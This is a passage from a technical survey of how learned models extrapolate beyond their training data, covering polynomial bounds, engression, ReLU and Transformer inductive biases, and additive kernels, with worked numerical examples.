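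The function √8/(x + 3) is smooth on [−1, 1] but blows up at x = −3. With perfect data, each extra polynomial degree multiplies the error on [−2, 2] by roughly ζ(2)/ζ(3) = 0.64, where ζ(x) is the same expression as in the Chebyshev formula. It also multiplies the effect of noise by ζ(2) = 3.73. If the measurements are accurate to one part in a million, a degree of about 8 best balances these two effects, and the error at the edge of [−2, 2] is about 0.03 (ignoring constant factors). Doubling the number of correct digits in the data reduces this error to about 0.0009.

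In one variable, approximation inside the training range improves exponentially with the number of terms, but a stable method, which also limits how much errors are amplified outside that range, improves only as a power of that number. In very many variables, approximation inside the range typically improves only as a power anyway. Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation can then improve at the same rate, which they call a "blessing of high dimensionality".

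How far the test box may extend depends on the smoothness of the target f. Variable i runs from −ω_i to ω_i in the test box, compared with −1 to 1 in the training box. Each variable has a number b_i, which is larger if f is less smooth in that variable, and f as a whole has a smoothness budget ε. For some p between 0 and 1, the theorem requires

Σ b_i (ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) − 1) < ε,

and it also requires the products b_i ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) to shrink fast enough from one variable to the next. With high probability, the largest error anywhere in the test box is then at most

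C (m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) + noise term,

where m is the number of training points, drawn uniformly from the training box, and C does not depend on m. With p = 1/2, for example, the first term falls almost as fast as 1/m. A smaller p gives faster convergence but raises the exponent on ζ, so the smoothness budget then allows only a smaller box.

With k carefully chosen polynomial terms, the largest error outside the training box is provably at most √k times the average error inside it. The choice works because the smoother variables need only low powers. Earlier bounds typically added a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, which more training data cannot remove. This bound instead multiplies the training error by a controlled factor, so it can go to zero as the training error shrinks.

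The noise term does not go to zero if every measurement can be off by up to χ in the worst possible way. For p = 1/2, the best accuracy the theorem then guarantees is proportional to χ^(2/3), so errors of a millionth in the data may become errors of a ten-thousandth in the prediction. The same exponent appears even inside the training box, and Adcock and colleagues suspect that it comes from their estimator or their analysis of it.

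The estimator in the theorem is also impractical because it would have to solve a separate least-squares problem for each of a vast number of polynomial families. A version for neural networks restricts the hidden-layer weights to prescribed values, and both versions require the size of the test box. The experiments therefore used ordinary methods without this information.

With an adaptive polynomial method and a target of 32 variables, the error still fell as a power of m when each side of the test box was 1.8 times as long as in training. The theorem guarantees convergence for that target only up to about 1.34 times. This suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, although a result for one function doesn't establish the worst case for the whole class.

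Fully connected networks trained on standard engineering test functions also extrapolated, but they needed far more data to do so. On a circuit model with six variables, the error fell as m^(−0.4) inside the training box and as m^(−0.19) in a box 1.3 times as wide, where m is the number of training examples. At those rates, halving the error takes about six times as many examples inside the training box and 38 times as many in the wider one. On a piston model, the error fell as m^(−0.44) inside the training box and as m^(−0.21) in a box 1.4 times as wide.

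Adcock and colleagues extend the theorem to operators, which turn one function into another, such as the map from a fluid's initial state to its later motion. They break each input function into a list of components and treat each component as one variable. In experiments, they trained networks on smooth inputs and tested them on rougher ones. For fluid flow and for seepage through a porous material, the error on the rougher inputs fell as a power of m, though it fell slowly when the material was piecewise constant. The theorem doesn't cover the standard architecture of these networks or their Gaussian and log-normal training inputs.

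### Reach from noise and from tails

Regression methods can also predict further outside the data by making assumptions about how the data vary. Shen and Meinshausen based a method called engression on their result for the model y = g(x + noise). Engression fits the whole distribution of y at each x instead of its average.

Suppose g(x) = x³, the training inputs run from −2 to 2, and the noise is added to the input and has a median of 0. The learner finds that 90% of responses at x = 1 lie below 3.375, which is also the median response at x = 1.5. The noise must therefore be below 0.5 in 90% of cases. At the edge, x = 2, 90% of responses lie below 15.625, so g(2.5) must be 15.625. The average response at x = 2 would not reveal this, because it blends responses from many shifted inputs.

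More noise lets the method estimate g further outside the data, the reverse of its usual effect. But if the noise never exceeds some limit, responses at the edge of the data carry no information about g beyond that distance. Even with unbounded noise, a finite sample contains few large shifts, so in practice the method can extrapolate a few times the typical size of the noise.

Engression uses a neural network that takes x and a random number r as inputs, and trains it to minimise

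average of |y − f(x, r)| − ½ |f(x, r) − f(x, r′)|,

where r and r′ are independent draws. The first term rewards outputs close to the measured response. The second rewards spread, without which the network would settle on the median. In an illustration with air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen predicted nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons and trained only on the lowest quarter of hydrocarbon readings. Engression followed the remaining data for some distance and then drifted moderately. Networks of the same design that learned only the average scattered widely beyond the boundary, and the scatter grew with the number of layers.

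Engression loses this advantage if the data follow y = g(x) + noise. For quadratic models, Shen and Meinshausen report that engression then produces a linear fit, which limits the error but misses the curve. The spread of responses within the support offers a partial check on which kind of noise is present. Noise in the input makes the responses spread out more where g is steep, while measurement noise of constant size does not.

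*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) drops the requirement that the noise enter before g and instead makes assumptions about extreme values. Its method converts x and y so that both follow the same Laplace distribution. It assumes that for large x, the median of the converted y approaches a simple, nearly linear formula. The method fits that formula near the edge of the data, extends it beyond the data, and converts the result back to the original scale.

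A case without noise shows why this can work. Suppose a fraction 1/x of inputs exceed x, for every x above 1, and y = x³. With 1,000 observations, the largest input is typically in the thousands, so an input of 10,000 usually lies outside the data. One input in 10,000 exceeds that value, and because y always rises with x, one output in 10,000 must exceed the matching output. The distribution of y puts that output at 10¹², which is 10,000³. The learner has recovered the right value from how quickly extreme inputs and outputs become rare, without fitting a cubic.

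Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error tends to zero as the threshold above which inputs count as large rises with the sample size. The absolute error can still be very large, since 1% of 10¹² is ten billion. For many heavy-tailed input distributions, the guarantee holds at any distance from the data, but for normally distributed inputs it holds only up to a limit that grows with the threshold.

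The method needs an input distribution with no upper limit. It predicts beyond the largest *observed* input, but more sampling would eventually reach that region, so it remains inside the training support. It can't help someone who has measured y only on [0, 1] by design and wants its value at 100. Its guarantees for ordinary additive noise also require that the noise not have much heavier tails than the signal, and that g behave roughly like a power of x for large x, which excludes a sine wave however much data the learner has.

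## What ordinary neural networks predict outside their data

The methods in the previous section work because someone chose a family, an anchor or a noise model. Most users of neural networks choose none of these, but train a standard network by gradient descent and accept whatever it predicts beyond the training support. Those predictions are often wrong, but they follow regular patterns.

### Straight lines along every ray

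The most common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. A network with one hidden layer of such units computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ·x is the dot product of the unit's weights with the input, and the constants bᵢ and c are called biases. Now pick a direction v and move outwards from the origin through the points tv, with t growing. The number inside unit i is t(wᵢ·v) + bᵢ, a straight line in t, which crosses zero at most once. So each unit switches on or off at most once along the ray. Past the last switch, every unit is either stuck at 0 or changing at a constant rate, and their sum is a straight line. Extra layers don't alter this, because far enough out each layer receives straight lines and produces straight lines from them.

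That argument shows only that the network's predictions eventually follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Beyond that range, a straight line always explained more than 99% of the variation in a trained network's predictions. For networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that the slope along a ray approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, which keeps the kernel in Domingos's formula fixed. In their experiments, the pattern also held for ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

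ReLU networks therefore failed outside their training data on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

A network can extrapolate poorly even when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, the network converges to the target β·x everywhere if the training support contains a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. A cube centred on the origin qualifies. When they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors outside the data were much larger.

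This condition is stricter than what is needed to identify a linear function. Measurements at positive x are enough to determine a line through the origin, but a ReLU network can also fit functions that bend, and those measurements don't constrain its predictions at negative x. Subtracting the average input from x and the average output from y can help. For the line 2 + 3x on [0, 1], this leaves the target 3x, with inputs on both sides of the origin. The theorem then covers x = 100, given a wide enough network and enough data.

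### The parabola

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² over [−3, 3]. A ReLU network fits the curve with a chain of short straight pieces and extends the last piece at each end. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so a good fit continues beyond x = 3 roughly as the line 6x − 9. This line gives 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36, and 591 at x = 100, where x² is 10,000.

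More data from the same interval improves the fit inside it, but the predictions outside are still straight lines. With twelve hidden units, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error within [−3, 3] from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing them better.

Other activation functions, the functions that units apply to their inputs, fail differently. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and a network of 64 of them flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is common in Transformers, the design behind most large language models. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and is flat in the other, but a network can grow in both directions by combining units that face opposite ways. Because x² rises on both sides, the trained network used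 34 units facing one way and 30 facing the other. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the target is 40,000.

Networks extrapolate better when their activation function resembles the target function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh target if the training range was wide enough. With a squaring activation, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic target well, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

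ReLU networks can extrapolate |x|, which is the sum of two ReLUs, max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Rocha and colleagues report essentially zero error on this function far outside the training data. They conclude that a ReLU network extrapolates correctly when the target is made of straight pieces and all its bends lie inside the training region.

This leaves out the third premise of the argument from structure, the learner's preference. The function max(0, x − 5) is 0 on [−3, 3], so adding any multiple of it to |x| leaves every training error unchanged. A network can therefore succeed on |x| only if training leaves no such bend outside the data. The linear targets in Xu and colleagues' experiments have no bends, yet networks trained on one-sided data still got them wrong.

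### Reverting to a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images or texts, drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best single answer possible without looking at the input. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, that answer is the share of each class in the training data.

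They tested convolutional networks on images and a Transformer on text, using eight datasets and three ways of scoring errors. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. Some networks also predicted their own margin of error, which widened on unfamiliar inputs, so the effect is not simply that all outputs shrink towards zero.

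A trained network tends towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs because its layers pass on less of their signal. Each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the internal features of the training examples vary, and the features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions. The signal weakens further at each layer, until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated the output that the biases alone would produce from a late layer onwards, and it closely matched the best constant prediction. A Gaussian kernel machine also falls back to a constant, but it does so because its similarity scores shrink with distance from the training data.

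Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. They do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that probabilities are bounded, and that many large networks contain layers that keep internal values within bounds. The experiments also change the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues follow a ray outwards, so the input keeps growing, while Kang and colleagues rotate digits, add noise or replace photographs with sketches, which mostly changes the input's direction. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(tx) = t f(x) for every positive t, so its output can be small for an input in an unfamiliar direction and still grow without limit as that input is scaled up.

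A predictable default can be useful even when it is not the right answer. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each possible response: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. The best constant prediction therefore gives abstaining the highest reward, and a network that reverts to this prediction on unfamiliar inputs will abstain.

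### Changing the coordinates

An ordinary network can follow a sine wave outside its training data if someone changes its inputs. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks, each with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units, to predict sin(x). They trained both on noise-free data from [−π, π] and tested them on [π, 3π]. One network received x, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). They ran the same comparison with TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts from a table of examples without changing its weights.

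| Inputs | Model | Error on [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Network | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | Network | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| x | TabPFN | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| (sin x, cos x) | TabPFN | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| (sin x, cos x) | Linear regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The errors are average absolute errors as a percentage of the target's average size. The contrast is large partly because the first of the two new inputs is the target, which the network only has to copy.

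Aguilar and colleagues say that changing the inputs turns extrapolation into interpolation. The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and x and x + 2π give the same point, so the training and test intervals both cover the whole circle. Aguilar and colleagues note that TabPFN does not extrapolate beyond the range of its training inputs, so its results support this description.

However, x = 3π is still outside the training support of x. The change of inputs can map it to values covered in training only because it discards which cycle x belongs to, and so cannot be reversed. Discarding that information is harmless only if the target repeats every 2π. The choice of inputs therefore already assumes this repetition, and the prediction beyond the data depends on it. The conversion of binary digits in Mitchell and colleagues' copying task likewise built in the assumption needed to extrapolate.

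The training data offer little support for the assumption that the target is periodic. The polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9! stays within 0.007 of sin(x) on [−π, π], but at x = 3π it equals about 796, while the sine is 0. If the polynomial were the true target, the network with periodic inputs would have an error of 99.8% on the test region.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can tell two such functions apart from noisy data. With 1,000 measurements spread evenly over [−π, π] and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no method can guarantee more than a 59% chance of choosing correctly between the sine and the polynomial. A single measurement at x = 2π would almost certainly identify the right function, because the polynomial is about 11.9 there and the sine is 0.

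The periodic inputs also have exactly the right period, and a small error in it would grow with distance, as with the fitted sine wave in the previous section. Hay and Sharon (2024), in *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*, describe an alternative called Snake, an activation function that adds a periodic wave to a straight line and learns the frequency during training. The user then doesn't need to know the period, but an error in the learned frequency grows in the same way. (Equation-learning networks, which combine several candidate functions, come up in the section on physical systems.)

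A change of coordinates can also make the target simpler without bringing the test points into the range of the training data. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy measurements of x² on [1, 2] and tested them on [2, 10]. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns the parabola into a line, log y = 2 log x. This change is reversible, so the test points remain outside the training data, with log x running from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test. The change helped only linear regression, which is restricted to lines and had an error of 3.2% on the logarithms. On the same logarithms, a neural network had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than its 85.1% on the raw numbers, and TabPFN had an error of 85.4%.

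### Learned projections

Training can sometimes find useful coordinates by itself. Suppose the target is a single-index model, f(x) = g(u·x), so the output depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum. If the weights of every first-layer unit are a multiple of u, the network's output also depends only on u·x. Moving the input any distance at right angles to u then leaves the prediction unchanged. A test point 1,000 units from every training example can therefore be as easy to predict as a nearby one, provided u·x falls within the range seen in training. Outside that range the network has to extrapolate g, and a ReLU network again does so with a straight line.

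Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) proved in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* that training can produce this alignment. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on a fresh example at each step with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little each time. The inputs were normally distributed and varied equally in every direction.

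Under these conditions, the average gradient for the first-layer weights is a combination of the network's current weight vectors plus a term that points along u. The data therefore add nothing new in any other direction, and with enough weight decay the random components left from initialisation shrink. The same argument works for targets that depend on several weighted sums.

Finding the direction also reduces the number of examples needed. When g is an increasing polynomial of odd degree p, the number of examples a ReLU network needs grows almost in proportion to the number of input variables d. For a kernel method that treats all directions alike, it grows as a power of d, with an exponent that increases with p.

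In practice the alignment is only approximate, which limits how far the network can extrapolate. If a unit's weights keep a component of length ε at right angles to u, moving the input a distance R in that direction can shift the unit's input by εR. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues need on the order of d/ε² steps to reach a given ε. By that bound, keeping the same accuracy ten times as far out takes a hundred times as many steps. (Their own accuracy guarantees are for new inputs from the training distribution.)

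Real inputs rarely vary equally in every direction, so requiring them to is a strong assumption. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) describes results in which a single gradient step aligns the first layer with the target direction, but these also assume equal variation. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) describes unequal variation as more challenging and less studied.

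### Inputs that never vary

The extreme case of unequal variation is an input that is 0 in every training example. By the chain rule, the gradient for a first-layer weight is the error signal at its unit times the weight's input. If that input is always 0, so is the gradient, and the weight keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

These leftover weights have no effect until the input changes. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), which also concerns data confined to part of the input space, uses the standard starting scheme, in which each first-layer weight has a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a typical weight is about 0.1 in size. If the missing input takes the value 50, it adds a random number of about 5 in size to each unit, and the prediction changes for reasons unrelated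 to the data.

Weight decay removes these weights gradually. In plain gradient descent, it multiplies each one by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. If ηλ is 0.0001, about 37% of the initial value remains after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000.

The network then ignores the input, which is correct if the target does not depend on it. In the copying task, where the last digit was always 0 in training, the target did depend on it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine whether ignoring the input is correct. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that any two learned functions that agree on the training data do equally well when averaged over every possible rule for the missing dimensions.

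### The preference for low-degree functions

When an input is always 1 in training, its weights do receive a gradient, but it is the same as the gradient for the units' biases, so the network treats the input as another constant. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies what networks learn in such cases when each input can only be 1 or −1.

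Suppose the target function is x₁x₂ and x₁ is always 1 in training. Then x₁x₂ and x₂ agree on every training example, and the networks that Abbe and colleagues analyse learn x₂. When x₁ is −1, the correct answer is −x₂, so these networks are wrong on every such input.

Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network approach the *minimum-degree interpolator*. Among all functions that fit the training data, this one puts the least weight on the highest-degree products, then on those of the next degree, and so on. For example, if the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always 1 in the training data, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₂ + x₃x₄.

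Abbe and colleagues explain the preference for low degrees most clearly for a random features model, a network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights while training changes only the output weights. With d inputs and a suitable activation function, a random unit contains each product of k inputs with a squared strength of about 1/dᵏ. Building such a product from these units takes output weights whose squared size is at least on the order of dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero favours low degrees because it finds the solution with the smallest weights. With 15 inputs, the squared size of the weights needed for x₁x₂ is roughly 15 times that for x₂. The theorem is exact only as the number of units and then the number of inputs grow without limit. Abbe and colleagues also prove that two kinds of linear network ignore a frozen input if their starting weights are small.

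The evidence for Transformers is experimental. In one test with 15 inputs, the target was x₁x₂, and the training data never had x₁ and x₂ both equal to −1. The Transformer learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which matches the product on the three combinations in the data but gives −3 instead of 1 on the fourth.

The preference is not universal. It is weaker in random features models with ReLU units. Some other networks put more weight on higher-degree products, and so does training with very high learning rates.

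Two papers look for the cause in Transformers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes that higher-degree functions need larger weights and lie where the graph of training error against the weights curves more sharply. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies sensitivity, which is how many single-input changes would alter the output. It proves that for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised Transformer always has some input whose output no single change would alter. Parity has no such input, because every change flips the answer. The same theory predicts that Transformers should be effectively unable to learn a function called FIRST, but they learned it in experiments at practical lengths.

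A preference for low-degree solutions can also help when it matches the real structure of the data. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers data in which a few hidden variables determine a larger number of observed inputs. It proves that every task then has a solution whose degree is at most the number of hidden variables, however many inputs there are.

A function's degree also depends on the coordinates. If the network receives x₁ and the product z = x₁x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂, the target becomes z, which has degree 1, and the wrong answer x₂ becomes x₁z, which has degree 2. The preference for low-degree functions then selects the correct function, even though x₁ never varies in training. Chen and colleagues prove that a network's architecture can have a similar effect. In simplified attention models, changing how the model represents input positions changes which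 functions count as low-degree.

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) corrected the failure on x₁x₂ by changing the architecture. They added a mask to the Transformer's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different inputs, to favour the combinations relevant to each task. On the unseen case of x₁x₂, a standard Transformer scored 0% in all five runs and the masked one scored 100%. For the majority vote of three inputs, the mask raised accuracy on unseen cases from 60% to 100%. On a harder task with numerical outputs, it cut the error by about two thirds.

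Building the same pattern into the starting weights instead of a mask left accuracy on the unseen x₁x₂ case at 0%, because training erased the pattern. The pattern survived in the mask, even though training could adjust that too. Ma and colleagues designed each mask by hand, knowing which inputs the target combines, so the Transformer did not have to learn that structure from the data.

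## Functions that split into parts with few variables

Ma and colleagues built masks that determined which inputs their Transformer combined. A less detailed assumption is that the target is an additive function, a sum of functions that each depend on only a few inputs. A learner can then work out each of these functions from data in which only that function's inputs vary, and add them up to predict the output for combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

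### Nineteen cells out of a hundred

Take a table with ten rows and ten columns, in which someone has measured only the first row and the first column. Write f(i, j) for the value in row i and column j. If every value is a row effect plus a column effect, f(i, j) = u(i) + v(j), then

f(i, j) = f(i, 1) + f(1, j) − f(1, 1),

because the right-hand side is u(i) + v(1) + u(1) + v(j) − u(1) − v(1). Ten row effects and ten column effects make 19 degrees of freedom, not 20, since adding a constant to every row effect and subtracting it from every column effect changes nothing. The 19 measured cells therefore fix all 100. With f(1, 1) = 3, f(7, 1) = 9 and f(1, 8) = 5, cell (7, 8) is 9 + 5 − 3 = 11.

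The nearest measured cell is (1, 8), six rows away, so a local predictor has almost no relevant data there. A Gaussian kernel of width 1, in the common form exp(−d²/2) for cells a distance d apart, gives the two cells a score of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the predictor returns its default constant.

With the additive formula, prediction error does not grow with distance from the data, as it does with a fitted polynomial. Every prediction outside the first row and column combines three measurements, so if each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation s, the prediction's error has a standard deviation of √3 × s, or about 1.73s. This is the same for cell (2, 2) and cell (10, 10).

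Which cells are measured matters more than how many. Suppose we instead measure the 25 cells in rows 1–5 and columns 1–5, and the 25 in rows 6–10 and columns 6–10. Adding 100 to the first five row effects and subtracting 100 from the first five column effects leaves all 50 measurements unchanged but raises every cell in rows 1–5 and columns 6–10 by 100. These 50 cells don't determine the table, although the earlier 19 did, because no measurement links the two blocks. Each measured cell links its row to its column, and the measurements determine an additive table exactly when chains of these links connect all the rows and columns.

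Besides identifiability, the prediction requires the target to be additive, and the 19 cells provide no evidence on that. Any 19 numbers in the first row and column fit some additive table. If none of them is zero, they also fit exactly one multiplicative table, f(i, j) = p(i)q(j), which also has 19 degrees of freedom and gives 9 × 5/3 = 15 in cell (7, 8). The true table may also be the additive one plus an interaction, 0.5(i − 1)(j − 1). This term is 0 throughout the first row and column, so it does not affect the 19 observed values, but it raises the value in cell (7, 8) by 21, to 32. Experimenters who change one factor at a time, such as one drug or one gene, collect data of this shape.

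### Kernels that compare a few inputs at a time

A kernel machine can make the additive prediction if its kernel has the right form. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, start with a separate kernel for each input and add up the scores:

k₁(x, x′) = k(x₁, x₁′) + k(x₂, x₂′) + … + k(x_D, x_D′),

where D is the number of inputs. In the table, cell (7, 8) now has a score of about 1 with cell (7, 1), because the rows match, and about 1 with cell (1, 8), because the columns match. Every function that this kernel can produce is additive, so one that fits the 19 cells exactly must give 11.

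The second-order kernel multiplies the scores for each pair of inputs and adds up the products. The third-order kernel does the same for triples, and so on. With D inputs, the order-D kernel is a single product, which is the ordinary Gaussian kernel if the kernel for each input is Gaussian. The full additive kernel is a weighted sum of all the orders. It contains nearly 2^D products, but a recursive formula computes the sum in roughly D² steps.

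Duvenaud and colleagues use this kernel in a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Fitting chooses the weight of each order, so the weights can indicate how many inputs interact at once. In one test, they used the sum of two sine functions, one along each axis, as the target and confined the training points to a small L-shaped area. The fitted model put most of the weight on the first order, recovered both sine functions and predicted the target's peak far from that area.

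Real datasets often look different. The next table gives the shares of variation that Duvenaud and colleagues estimated for seven of them.

| Dataset | Highest order allowed | First-order share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 10 | 77.6% | 1st order, 77.6% |
| concrete | 8 | 70.6% | 1st order, 70.6% |
| servo | 4 | 58.7% | 1st order, 58.7% |
| housing | 10 | 0.1% | 3rd order, 80.6% |
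| liver | 6 | 0.0% | 3rd order, 99.7% |
| pima | 8 | 0.1% | 6th order, 96.4% |
| pumadyn-8nh | 8 | 0.0% | 8th order, 99.5% |

In four of the seven, first-order terms explain almost nothing. These shares depend on the fitted model, and they may overstate the interactions somewhat. An input with a very wide kernel scores close to 1 everywhere, so a high-order product can also describe a function that hardly depends on some of its inputs. The prediction errors fit the general picture, though. On the concrete data, the additive kernel's mean squared error was 0.089, against 0.157 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.149 for first-order terms alone. On the housing data it was slightly worse than the Gaussian kernel, at 0.102 against 0.092. (These were ordinary splits into training and test data, not tests of extrapolation.)

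The number of degrees of freedom grows quickly with the order of interaction allowed. With eight inputs that can each take ten values, an additive function of single inputs has 73 degrees of freedom. Allowing pairs to interact raises that to 2,341, and allowing triples raises it to 43,165. An unrestricted function has 100 million, one for each possible input. Parity, which the Gaussian kernel machines failed on, is an interaction of all d digits at once, so no lower-order kernel can represent it.

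When the order is low and known, the saving is large. Suppose that each of 20 treatments is either present or absent, and that they interact only in pairs. The response to treatments a, b and c together is then

f(abc) = f(ab) + f(ac) + f(bc) − f(a) − f(b) − f(c) + f(none).

Similar formulas give the response to larger sets, so 211 experiments (one with no items, 20 with single items and 190 with pairs) determine the response to all 1,048,576 combinations of the 20 items. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) applies the same algebra to probability distributions, where the interactions add up in the exponent. It requires the list of allowed interactions to be closed downwards, meaning that if the list includes a set of attributes, it also includes every smaller set within it.

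### What a fixed similarity between components can learn

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Samuel Lippl and Kim Stachenfeld analysed kernel models whose inputs consist of components, such as a shape and a colour. In these models, the similarity between two inputs depends only on which components they share. They found that such a model can only add up values assigned to each combination of components that occurred in training, a property they call conjunction-wise additivity.

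When each input consists of a shape and a colour, training examples that share only a new input's shape contribute the same amount whatever its colour is, and those that share only its colour contribute the same amount whatever its shape is. If the pair never occurred in training, no example shares both, so the prediction is a constant plus a shape value plus a colour value. With three components, pairs that occurred in training can have their own values, so the model can also handle tasks in which two components interact, provided it has seen the relevant pairs.

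A model of this kind can learn to add hidden numbers attached to symbols, and it can also learn a ranking. After training on "A beats B" and "B beats C", it can give each item a score and predict that A beats C from the difference between their scores. This difference is an additive function of the pair.

It cannot learn transitive equivalence. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the answer should be positive for two items of the same class and negative otherwise. A person who learns that A matches B and B matches C can conclude that A matches C. Suppose that none of the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC occurred in training. The model's answer to each is then u(first item) + v(second item), where u and v include the constant. Correct answers require

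u(A) + v(C) > 0 and u(D) + v(F) > 0, but u(A) + v(F) < 0 and u(D) + v(C) < 0.

Adding the first two inequalities shows that u(A) + u(D) + v(C) + v(F) is positive, but adding the last two shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of values satisfies all four, however many other pairs the training data contain. This problem goes away if training changes the representation so that it encodes each item's class. The pair A and C then looks the same as the pair A and B, which the model has already seen.

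Even when an additive solution exists, the model may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this happens. In one, called a memorisation leak, the model stores part of each training answer in a value for that exact combination, and the stored part does not carry over to new combinations.

To calculate the effect in the table, suppose the kernel gives two cells 1 for a shared row, 1 for a shared column and an extra m if they are the same cell. The model is trained only on the three cells with values 3, 9 and 5. It predicts 11 for cell (7, 8) when m = 0 but 5.14 when m = 1, although it fits all three training cells exactly in both cases.

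The other failure is shortcut bias, in which the model gives a value to a component that happened to accompany one answer in training. Suppose the answer is −1 for squares and +1 for every other shape, whatever their colour. The training examples are a blue square, a blue circle, and a red circle, triangle, star and cross. The two circles have the same answer, so a purely additive model learns that colour has no effect, and it correctly returns −1 for a red square. With m = 1, the model again fits every training example, but it returns +0.07 for the red square. All the red examples were positive, so the model attached a positive value to red, and this outweighs the negative value it attached to squares.

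Both calculations use a kernel that stays fixed during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld report that the theory also captured the behaviour of convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers trained on tasks with the same structure.

### Guarantees for additive targets

For the table, a chain of links between rows and columns was enough. When inputs are continuous and the fit is only approximate, a guarantee also depends on how strong the links are. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) consider sums of arbitrary functions of single inputs or small groups of inputs. Each input's distribution must stay roughly the same between training and testing, but the way the inputs combine may change much more. They prove that such models extrapolate if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, meaning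 that no combination of the features is almost constant in the training data.

Without this condition, the training data may not determine f₁ and f₂ separately. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, for instance, the data determine only the sum f₁(x) + f₂(x). The functions f₁(x) = 5x and f₂(x) = −5x then fit as well as two functions that are always 0, but the two pairs' sums differ by 5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. As Shen and Meinshausen note, the guarantee concerns average performance under the new distribution, so errors can still be large at rare inputs.

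Dong and Ma's learner is also given which inputs enter which part. A learner trained only on images has to discover the parts as well. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into numbers called latent variables and then rebuilds the image from them with a decoder. Their decoder was additive, meaning that it produced one image for each block of latent variables and added the images together.

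"Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation" proves that if the decoder and the true image-making process are both additive, and the network reconstructs every training image perfectly, then each block of latent variables corresponds to one object. The decoder then also produces the correct image for new combinations of object states, as long as each state appeared in training. This Cartesian-product extrapolation does not cover states that an object never took in training.

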